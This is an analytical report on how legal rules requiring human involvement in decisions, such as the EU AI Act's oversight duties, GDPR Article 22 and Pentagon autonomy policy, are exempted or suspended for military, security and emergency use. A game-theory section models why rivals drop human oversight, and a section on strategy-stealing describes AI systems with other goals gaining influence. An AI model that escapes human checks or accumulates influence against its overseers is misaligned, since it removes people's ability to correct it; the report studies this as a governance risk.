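# National Security Exemptions and Emergency Suspensions of Rules That Require Human Involvement

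## What are human-involvement rules, and why might competition undo them?

A human-involvement rule is a law, policy or agreement that requires a person to make, check or be able to reverse a decision, or that requires human workers to do a certain task. Such rules appear in data-protection law, military directives, the European Union's AI Act and many old agreements between unions and employers. They often exempt armed forces and security services, and governments can often suspend them in an emergency.

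These exemptions and suspensions matter to anyone who worries about a slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might drift out of human control without a sudden AI takeover, argues that states stay responsive to their citizens partly because they need them. Officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police can refuse an order. The paper lists mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among its remedies but doubts it would last, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If that is right, we should expect the rules to be weakest in wars and emergencies, when it matters most that officials and soldiers can refuse.

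### Three examples, and a kind of rule to set aside

The administrative example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law of 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A lender whose software rejects applicants without human review must either qualify for an exception or involve a person in the decision.

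The US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) include weapons that an operator supervises and can override, but which pick and engage targets on their own after activation.

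The factory example dates from 1897, when the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, a union of skilled British metalworkers, was in a bitter dispute with employers. On 4 September, The Spectator relayed the employers' grievances, including the union's objection to one man working two machines, "however simple", and to low-paid men working more or less automatic ones. The description is hostile to the union, but it shows a fairly clear rule that each machine must have its own operator, whether or not it needs one.

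The same dispute was also about the eight-hour day. *Trade Unions and the Engineering Industry Dispute at Barrow-in-Furness, 1897–98* (2008) lists both working hours and new machinery among the issues in the lockout, which ran from July 1897 to January 1898. Limits on hours protect the people who work, but they don't require that anybody work at all. A factory with no workers would comply with them, and would have no one to give leave to or bargain with, but it would break a rule of one man to one machine. Of the two demands, therefore, only the machine rule is a direct precedent for a law that requires human involvement in decisions.

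Protective rules are still indirect evidence, because they also cost employers money. The Spectator reported a complaint that the union's whole course of conduct reduced output and made production more expensive, which raised the selling price. A government that lifts limits on hours in wartime shows how it treats expensive labour rules under pressure, but not whether it would let a machine take over the job.

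### Gates and switches

Writers on automation usually say that a person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch, able to stop or change the process. The two are one step apart on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

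That step matters a great deal in a race because only a gate limits the machine to a person's speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and adds that it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. When an AI agent is designed to plan and act through a long task, a person cannot approve each action. The competitive penalty, which is what an actor loses by keeping people involved when its rivals do not, therefore comes mostly from gates. Baum and Laux report that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, but they class the oversight required by the AI Act as closer to a switch. The Pentagon's directive allows switches in combat and places its gates much earlier, by requiring senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

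### The strategy-stealing assumption

Competition does not obviously threaten any of this, since people with unusual or expensive values often survive in competitive markets. The best-known argument for optimism comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control 1%, one might hope that humans would end up deciding what happens to 99% of the future. Christiano supports this with a symmetry argument that he credits to Jessica Taylor. If the humans are split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems, then each group can copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, such as making the same investments or building the same machines. A hundred equal players with equal strategies should finish with equal shares, so humans should end up with 99% of the influence.

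The middle step is the assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long run, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of "flexible" influence, the kind people can decide how to use later. Christiano did not think this was strictly true and listed eleven ways it could fail, but he kept it as a good enough approximation.

Competitors can usually copy a rival's strategy because most ways of gaining power work regardless of what the power is for. An AI that serves its owner can earn money the same way a rogue AI would, except that the owner keeps the money. But some people want humans to keep making certain decisions, such as judges ruling on cases or officers ordering strikes. A rival's best strategy may be to remove humans from those decisions, and anyone who copies it gives up the human involvement they were trying to keep.

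In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the thing valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents care about. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be wildly uncompetitive in the long run, and that keeping it important would take massive constraints on competition, a path he does not favour. Human values might still compete, with AI doing the work. A human-involvement rule prevents that arrangement for the decisions it covers, because it requires the labour itself to be human.

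Losing human involvement matters more to some people than others, depending on why they want it. A person who only wants fair decisions, and trusts a machine to make them, loses nothing. The loss matters to people who do not trust the machine, or who value taking part in government for its own sake.

Christiano's post also sketches a remedy. A large majority can stop a minority instead of having to copy it to compete. A rule that binds every competitor works in a similar way. If no engineering shop in the country may put one man on two machines, every shop pays for the extra men, but none loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying. Foreign competition could still put them at a disadvantage.

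### Two rivals and a fine

The logic can be stated exactly as a small game in which two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep humans in their decisions or drop them. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps humans | B drops humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A drops humans** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its humans, A gets 4 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping them. If B drops its humans, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 by dropping, and that one-point difference is the competitive penalty. A does better by dropping in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both drop their humans and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 4 each if both had kept them.

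The strategy-stealing argument is also less reassuring here than it seems. By copying B, A keeps an equal share, but of a total of 4 instead of 8. Carlsmith calls situations like this negative-sum dynamics and regards them as the easier sort of problem, since every party would prefer the other outcome and has a reason to coordinate. His harder sort involves a rival that has an advantage nobody else would want to copy and that doesn't want a deal. If B would most prefer a world with no humans in charge of anything, it would not be tempted by (4, 4).

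Now suppose an authority above both of them charges 2 to whoever drops.

- If B keeps, A gets 4 by keeping and 5 − 2 = 3 by dropping.
- If B drops, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 − 2 = 0 by dropping.

With the fine, each side does better by keeping humans involved, whatever its rival does. Any fine above 1 would have had the same effect, and neither side pays it once both comply.

In a war, the payoff from dropping alone might rise from 5 to 9, because the faster side can win outright. If B keeps, A then gets 4 by keeping and 9 − 2 = 7 by dropping, so the fine no longer deters A. It still works if B drops, because A gets 1 by keeping and 0 by dropping. So the more A trusts B to obey the rule, the more A gains by breaking it. In the stable outcomes, one side drops its humans and the other keeps them and gets 1. To restore the rule, the fine would have to exceed 5. War would probably change the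 other numbers as well. If the side left behind is conquered, its payoff might be −3 instead of 1. A fine of 2 would then fail even if B drops, because A would get 0 by dropping and −3 by keeping.

A fine also depends on someone noticing the violation. In the original game, a fine of 2 that is imposed only half the time costs a cheat 1 on average. That equals the gain from cheating, so A has no reason to prefer obeying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that inspectors of nuclear treaties rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has nothing comparable. For example, inspectors may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval.

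Competition between states is a bigger problem, because a government can fine a bank or a factory, but no authority has that kind of power over governments. The state that enforces the rule at home also competes abroad, and the ministry that would have to insist on a slower weapon answers to the same cabinet that wants to win the war. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that countries that rely on humans for defence may be at a significant disadvantage to countries willing to hand more power to AI. It also cites MacInnes and colleagues, political scientists who hold that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

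Rivals sometimes keep to a rule even when nobody enforces it. Suppose A and B play the game repeatedly, and each will drop its humans for good as soon as the other does. Cheating then brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, while keeping the rule brings 4 every round. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of a further round is always at least one in three. If cheating brings 9 at first instead of 5, that chance must be at least five in seven, or about 71%. So a long rivalry in which each side can see what the other does might sustain a rule, but a war that a single surprise could decide probably would not. These payoffs are invented, and only evidence can settle whether the real gain from dropping the human is closer to 5 or 9.

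### Four exits

Rules of this kind can give way by four legal routes, and it helps to keep them apart.

An exemption, or carve-out, puts an activity outside the rule from the start, as the EU AI Act does with systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Military rules also have exemptions. The Department of Defense directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms.

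A derogation is a departure from a rule that still applies, on conditions set by the rule itself. Article 22 has three derogations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that an organisation may fully automate a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. The organisation must then safeguard the person's rights by other means, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

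A waiver is a decision by a named official to drop a requirement in a particular case, for instance to let one urgently needed weapon skip a review. A suspension lifts the whole rule for a period, usually the length of a war or an emergency. Britain suspended union rules in its munitions factories in 1915, and the government promised to restore them after the war (the "restoration pledge").

Suspensions, waivers and exemptions leave very different evidence. A suspension has a date, so researchers can check what was happening just before it and whether the rule was later restored. An official signs a waiver, though the public may never see it. An exemption is part of the rule from the start, so no later decision shows anyone giving in to a rival. Counting only the rules that governments withdrew therefore misses the areas where no rule ever applied.

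### The claim, and what would count against it

This report tests the claim that human-involvement rules last only where competition is weak and fail where they matter most. The claim has two versions. In the exclusion version, lawmakers exempt the most competitive areas in advance, so the rules never apply there. In the withdrawal version, the rules apply in those areas at first, but governments withdraw them once competitive pressure rises.

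Some direct testimony supports the withdrawal version. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, including an architect of defence surveillance systems. The law in the architect's country makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, and the architect said explicitly that the law, not the technology, held automation back. The architect expected the law to change rapidly in an active conflict. This is one person's forecast, but that person works under such a rule.

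The best evidence against the exclusion version would be a binding rule in which governments actually require a human in an intensely competitive field. Control over nuclear weapons is the obvious candidate. An exemption that covers back-office work as readily as combat would also count against it, since competition could not plausibly explain exempting back-office work.

The withdrawal version would be weaker if a rule stayed in force throughout a war even though dropping it would have helped, or if governments scrapped such rules just as often in calm years. A rule that is suspended and later restored is harder to interpret, because it fits the idea that pressure drives these rules out but weakens the underlying fear that human influence won't return once it is lost.

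Testing the claim that competition undoes human-involvement rules requires a measure of competition that does not depend on what happened to the rule, such as how fast rivals are arming or whether one of them has already stopped involving humans. Without such a measure, a defender of the claim can always say that a rule survived because competition was weak.

The same pattern could have other causes, such as the division of legal powers. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU lawmakers might have left out the security services even if those states had no rivals. If that were the only cause, one would expect national governments to fill the gap with human-involvement rules of their own, and one can check whether they have.

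Secrecy is another reason for exemptions, which let intelligence agencies avoid outside inspectors and public registers. But it explains an exemption from disclosure much better than an exemption from having a person decide, because an officer can approve a decision in secret.

The last explanation is that the surviving rules may last because they impose almost no burden. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies, disputes their premise that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and concludes that the policies give a false sense of security. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that where regulation leaves out systems with some human involvement, developers benefit from claiming a "human in the loop" without giving further details. A rule that a clerk can satisfy with an inattentive click creates hardly any competitive disadvantage,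 so its survival through a war would be little evidence that a more burdensome rule could survive one. Each surviving rule's burden therefore has to be measured, in seconds, money or lost battles, before the rule can count as a counterexample.

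## What does the EU AI Act exempt for military, security and emergency use?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices, and most of its other duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need safety certification, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). The rest are sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, asylum and the remote identification of people by their faces (Annex III). Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

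These duties do not apply to armies and intelligence services when they use AI for military or national security purposes. Police and border guards must meet most of them, but the Act lets them skip one important human check and start using some systems before getting permission.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14, the Act's main rule on human involvement, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and halt the system with a stop button or similar means.

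For most systems, this means the person can stop the system but does not have to approve its actions in advance. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to decide how much control to build in.

Paragraph 5 is stricter. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database, usually at a distance and without their participation. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

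These high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. If a type of system is already on the market when the rules start, and its design doesn't change significantly, public authorities that use it have until 2 August 2030 to comply. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases, such as the Schengen Information System, must comply by the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

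The Omnibus narrowed the scope of Article 14 without changing its wording. The article no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

The lawmakers justified the delay by citing missing technical standards, missing national authorities and the cost of complying without them. These are problems for ordinary firms and offices. The first retreat from Article 14, a sixteen-month delay for the uses in Annex III, therefore came in civilian life, where one would expect the least trouble if the claim that competition undoes such rules were right. Commercial competition may have played a part, since the preamble to the Omnibus also lists competitiveness as an aim.

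### The wording of the exemption

Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption has no further conditions, requires no official approval and does not expire.

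The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exemption to a system's purpose, so the same software can be exempt in military use and covered in civilian use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed for" the exempt purposes, which is a little misleading because an army's military use of an ordinary civilian product is also outside the Act.

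That last point comes from *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under Recital 24, a firm that markets one system for both an exempt purpose and a civilian or police purpose must make it comply with the Act, because the system is not "exclusively" for exempt uses. An intelligence service that buys the system still has no obligations under the Act when using it for national security. The service would not have to assign anyone to press the stop button, even though the firm would have to include one.

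How much the exemption matters depends on what suppliers do. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects firms that serve both civilian and military customers to need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Vogiatzoglou doubts that the second version would be profitable and suspects that the exemption may turn out to be more a show of power than a provision firms use. But the Act lets a firm sell the compliant version to everybody, which is cheaper as long as the human controls do not slow the military customer down. If they do, a second version is worth building for a customer who would pay for the extra speed. Vogiatzoglou's suspicion that the exemption may go largely unused therefore seems more plausible for cameras and data-analysis software than for weapons, which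 have no civilian buyers.

"Regardless of the type of entity" means that a private contractor who sifts intercepted messages for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself. It also means that soldiers who check travellers' identities at a border are not exempt, because they are doing border control.

Article 2(3) also addresses systems that are not on the EU market. The Act normally applies to a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU, but not if they use the output exclusively for the exempt purposes. A European intelligence service can therefore use the output of an American system that no European regulator has examined.

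The wording of Article 2(3) does not mention speed, urgency or an enemy. It exempts systems that pick targets in battle, but also systems that rank applicants for security clearance, even though rivals gain nothing if an official spends an afternoon on each file. Fear of falling behind therefore cannot explain all of the exemption.

### A recognition system that moves from an army to a border

Suppose that in 2028 an army buys a face-recognition system to spot known fighters near one of its bases. The manufacturer sells the system only to armed forces. The Act places no obligations on the army or the manufacturer, so it doesn't require anyone to certify the system or to confirm a match before the soldiers act on it.

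A year later the army lends the system to the border police, who use it to compare every face in the queue at a crossing with a watchlist. Under Recital 24, a system used "temporarily or permanently" outside its military purpose for civilian, police or public security purposes comes within the Act. Whoever uses it for the new purpose should make it comply, which here means the border police and not the manufacturer.

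Police who repurpose an exempt military system could face a heavy compliance burden. They would probably count as its new provider, because they changed its purpose, and would have to show that it meets requirements its designers ignored. Article 25 obliges the original provider to help a new one with documents and technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, an exception the European Parliament and Council kept when they rewrote the article in the Omnibus. An arms manufacturer has good reason to put that restriction into its contracts. It is also doubtful that Article 25 binds a firm whose original sale was exempt.

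Once the system is in scope, Article 14 applies, so two people must confirm each match unless that would be disproportionate at the border under EU or national law. If the police only compared each traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport, this would be verification, which Annex III does not treat as remote identification. The Act's ban on live face recognition by police in public places would not apply, because border control points do not count as publicly accessible spaces.

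If the manufacturer had put the first unit into service before December 2027, the police might argue that they had until August 2030 to comply.

In practice, the system might not come back under the Act. Outsiders might not find out about the loan, since exempt systems appear in no EU database and the national authorities that enforce the Act do not track them. Or the government might admit the loan and argue that the watchlist protects national security because it contains suspected terrorists.

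Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised the exemption. Vogiatzoglou reports that they feared governments could call a threat a matter of national security in order to use intrusive systems well beyond real national security situations, for example in border management. Vogiatzoglou also cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent of governments invoking national security to escape EU oversight.

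Systems also move from civilian to military use, probably more often than the reverse, since useful AI typically starts with commercial providers. The Act treats this move differently, leaving the military free to switch off the oversight controls that a civilian system comes with.

### Where national security ends

Whether the Act applies to the border police depends on the distinction between national security and public security. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, drew that distinction in *La Quadrature du Net* in October 2020. The case concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecommunications companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations.

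The Court defined national security as a state's foremost interest in protecting its essential functions and society's basic interests. This includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. But EU law defines public security in almost the same terms, as protection against serious threats to institutions, essential services and the survival of the population.

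National security and public security differ in how serious and how immediate the threat is. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable. Public security covers the general and permanent risk of unrest and serious crime. The Court let governments order companies to keep everyone's records only while the government faced a severe national security threat of this kind, for a limited time, and subject to review by a court or an independent body.

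Under that test, a watchlist that the police switch on after a specific warning of an attack on the crossing might qualify as national security for some weeks, but a camera that scans every traveller every day of the year would not. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply such a test when a developer puts a system on the market, because the same threat can be foreseeable now and part of the background later. This is a good objection for sellers. Users can apply the test more easily, but the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for announcing that a threat has faded and that the exemption has therefore ended.

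In its 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the Commission calls for interpreting the exclusions narrowly so that they do not undermine the Act's protective aims, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can settle how the exclusions should be interpreted.

### Who asked for the exemption

The exemption grew during the negotiations. The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes and did not mention national security. In December 2022 the governments in the Council adopted a position that added defence and national security and covered every type of entity. The European Parliament kept the Commission's military-only exemption in its position of June 2023. Smuha (2025) describes the disagreement over scope that followed and the compromise of December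 2023 in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act for lawyers.

The governments got most of what they wanted. The exemption still covered national security and kept the wording about the type of entity, but the word "exclusively", which they had dropped from the Commission's draft, was restored.

Vogiatzoglou traces the formula to 2021, before the dispute over AI, when the governments responded to *La Quadrature du Net* by trying to write an almost identical exemption into a planned regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. Their dispute with the Court was about telephone and internet records, and they reused the same solution in the AI Act. This suggests that they were defending their control over surveillance at least as much as they were worrying about rivals with faster machines. The two motives can overlap, because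 intelligence services also compete with one another.

The same negotiations changed the rules for police, though not always in the governments' favour. The Commission's draft required two people to confirm a biometric match, with no exceptions. The governments added an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work. The draft would also have let police start using live face recognition in an urgent case and ask for permission during or after the operation. It set no deadline for asking, but the final text does.

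### Does the treaty justify it?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 of the AI Act cites this provision to justify the whole exemption. It also cites the special operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it. The further reasons for exempting military uses are the separate treaty chapter on defence policy and the argument that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force.

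In *La Quadrature du Net*, the governments had similarly relied on Article 4(2) to argue that EU law did not apply to their laws on communications records because these served national security. The Court disagreed, holding that EU law applies when a government requires private companies to carry out such measures, as these governments did with telecommunications firms, but not when the state's own authorities act alone.

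Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption in Article 2(3) may be too broad. The Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, but Article 2(3) also exempts private firms. The Court's reading has the rank of primary EU law, so it overrides an ordinary regulation like the AI Act. On this reasoning, a future judgment could narrow the exemption.

A fairly strong reply is that the Court was deciding how far an existing directive reached, whereas lawmakers drafting a new law can choose its reach. In the same judgment, the Court contrasted that directive with the EU's 1995 data-protection directive, which had excluded state security in general terms, whoever handled the data. "Regardless of the type of entity" looks like an attempt to write a similarly broad exclusion. If that is right, the treaty allows the EU to exempt private contractors but does not require it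 to. Vogiatzoglou's argument then weakens the official justification more than the exemption itself, because the lawmakers cannot say that the treaty left them no choice about private firms.

Since 2021 the EU has funded joint military research through the European Defence Fund, whose rules exclude the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over the selection and striking of human targets. The rules leave some room for defensive countermeasures. This condition applies only to EU funding and does not bind armies, but it shows that the treaty did not keep the EU from writing a human-involvement rule for weapons.

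### What law still covers an exempt system

Defenders of the exemption can reply that other laws still apply to exempt systems. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Human rights treaties bind the security services in peacetime as well. Vogiatzoglou points out that every EU member state has accepted the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, and remains liable if its AI systems violate them.

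These laws concern what happens to people and mostly don't specify who or what decides. No humanitarian treaty explicitly requires that a person approve a strike or be able to call it off. Lawyers disagree about whether the treaties' duties imply such a requirement, since they are written as if somebody plans and decides on an attack. Armed forces have partly addressed this with their own policies.

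Human rights law does sometimes require human involvement at a particular point. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a body independent of the executive must authorise the bulk interception of communications. States compete hard in intelligence, so the ruling is some evidence that such a rule can survive there. However, the independent body approves an operation, and machines may then search millions of messages without anyone approving each search.

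The European Convention on Human Rights is supposed to cover what the AI Act leaves out, but its protection can also be weaker in wartime. Article 15 lets a government derogate from many of its duties under the Convention, including respect for private life, in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never derogate from the ban on torture.

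EU data-protection law can reach some exempt systems as well, mainly when their data come from private companies.

### Exits for police, border guards and rescuers

The Act has no clause that lets a government suspend Article 14 for the length of an emergency. There was less need for one because the Act never covered the armed forces. It does have several narrower exceptions for the authorities it covers.

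Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person check only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate in their work. Even then, the rest of Article 14 applies, so someone must be able to override the system. These authorities are also the most likely users of remote identification. The two-person check, the Act's strictest general requirement for human confirmation, may therefore apply mainly to users who seldom have a legal basis for using such a system at all.

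The two-person check seems to add little work. The preamble allows the operator to be one of the two people, and an automatic entry in the system's log can be enough to record that each of them looked. If a crossing has 50,000 travellers a day and its system wrongly flags one in a thousand (both numbers are invented), it gets 50 false alarms a day. If each person needs two minutes per alarm, two people spend a total of 200 minutes a day on them and one person spends 100, so the exception saves 100 minutes of work. Border staff would notice that saving. Staffing and queues explain this exception better than rivalry does, because a police force that does the second check doesn't give any other force an advantage, and a smuggler rarely gains much from a two-minute delay.

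Live face recognition by police in public places has much heavier safeguards. Article 5 prohibits it, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member states may choose to adopt. These let police use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to counter an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes.

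Even then, police need permission from a court or an independent authority before they start. Article 5(3) lets them start without it in a justified case of urgency but, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains, they must ask for it within 24 hours, and the authority's decision binds them. A similar rule in Article 26 gives police who search recorded footage for a suspect 48 hours to ask.

A high-risk system normally has to be assessed before it goes on the market or into use. Under Article 46, the authority that enforces the Act in a country can waive this requirement for a limited period, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. If waiting for a waiver would take too long, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system at once and request the waiver during or after the use, according to Article 46(2) in SpringLex's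 copy of the Act.

| Urgent use | Latest time to ask | After a refusal | Human check that stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition, Article 5(3) | 24 hours | Stop at once; delete the data, results and outputs | No decision with adverse legal effects on the output alone |
| Search of recorded footage, Article 26(10) | 48 hours | Stop at once; delete the linked personal data | No decision with adverse legal effects on the output alone |
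| Uncertified high-risk system, Article 46(2) | "Without undue delay" | Stop at once; discard the results and outputs | All of Article 14 |

The deadlines apply to the police, and Article 5(3) sets none for the court. An operation that lasts two days could be over before a judge rules on it. Deleting the data afterwards does not undo an arrest, though the arrest will have needed a human decision. Even when a terrorist attack is threatened, the most urgent case that the Act covers, the police may act before a judge rules but may not leave the decision to the machine. This requirement is already in force, because the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. eucrim puts the maximum fine for breaking them at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The requirement is a counterexample to the claim that such rules vanish when the stakes are high, but it adds little burden because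 an officer has to be there to make the arrest anyway.

Article 46 protects human oversight less than the table suggests. It waives only the assessment procedure, and the enforcement authority may grant the waiver only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. But after an earthquake, a rescue service could start using an uncertified system to decide which callers get an ambulance first. The dispatchers must be able to overrule the system, but nobody would yet have tested whether they can. If the authority later refuses the waiver, the service must discard the rankings, but it will already have sent ambulances based on them.

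Article 46's exemption from the assessment currently has no practical effect. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, and the Omnibus did not change that date, but the requirements that the assessment checks do not apply until December 2027.

### The same exemption elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Its parties also need not apply it when they protect their national security interests, provided they still act consistently with international law, including human rights law. Vogiatzoglou finds this exemption particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, has no general exclusion for national security.

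South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to arrange human supervision of "high-impact" AI. It exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by government decree. South Korea has no equivalent of Article 4(2) and no supranational court whose jurisdiction it might want to limit, so the EU's division of powers cannot be the general reason for such exemptions. South Korea's heavily armed neighbour fits the competitive explanation, but secrecy would explain the Korean exemption about as well.

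As a member state, Italy was free to set its own rules for the military and security uses that the EU Act exempts. Its AI law, passed in September 2025, reserves judicial decisions to human judges and makes officials responsible for decisions they prepare with AI. But it exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces' defence work, the national cybersecurity agency's security tasks and some police operations for national security. Those bodies must still respect the rights in the Italian constitution, though the law does not require them to keep a person in any decision.

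## What happens to the right to a human decision under data-protection law?

Data-protection law restricted fully automated decisions long before the AI Act. The EU's 1995 data-protection directive contained such a rule, and the GDPR carried it over into Article 22, which has applied since May 2018. Governments have already used some of the exceptions to this restriction, and courts have ruled on them.

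### A ban with everyday exceptions

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that it bans them, in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA. An organisation can therefore break Article 22 of the GDPR even if the person affected never complains. The Court also held that a credit score can count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can hardly avoid the ban by having a clerk pass the score on. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links the ban to human dignity because the ban protects people from becoming mere objects of a machine's decision.

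Explicit consent, a contract or a law can lift the ban. With consent or a contract, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person state their view and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. A human then gets involved only after the decision, and only for people who ask. If, hypothetically, a bank's software rejected 1,000 applicants and 30 of them asked for a human review, the bank would need staff for 30 reviews.

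A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not require human intervention to be one of them. The GDPR's preamble calls for human intervention, but it is not binding. A parliament could therefore let a tax office fully automate its assessments without declaring an emergency or citing security.

### Leaving the GDPR, or restricting rights within it

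Article 2(2) of the GDPR exempts activities that fall outside EU law, and the preamble gives national security as the example. It also exempts what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which includes the common defence policy. A ministry that relies on Article 2(2) does not have to show that the exemption is necessary.

In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou reads the Court's case law narrowly and concludes that EU data-protection law still applies to security work if an internet provider or a police force originally collected the data. This reading may go further than the Court did, since *La Quadrature du Net* concerned duties that governments had placed on companies.

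For activities covered by the GDPR, Article 23 allows a member state to restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including the right to a human decision, to protect national security, defence, public security, public health or another important public interest. It must do so through a legislative measure that respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The measure must also specify, among other things, its purpose and scope, the organisations it covers and the safeguards against abuse.

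Suppose a bank's software automatically freezes the account of a customer whose name resembles one on a list of terrorist financiers. The bank is a private firm, so the GDPR applies, and a government that wants to deny the customer a human review has to pass a measure that meets all the conditions of Article 23. If an intelligence service froze the account itself, the customer would lose access to the money just the same, but the GDPR would require no justification.

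### Police and the Council of Europe's treaty

Police work has its own EU data-protection law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. Unlike under the GDPR, consent or a contract cannot justify such a decision. The directive also has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 23 that would let a government restrict Article 11 in an emergency. On paper, the police therefore have a stricter human-involvement rule than a bank does, even though police mistakes and delays can lead to deaths. This counts against the idea that lawmakers relax such rules wherever the stakes rise, though the directive, like the GDPR, does not cover national security.

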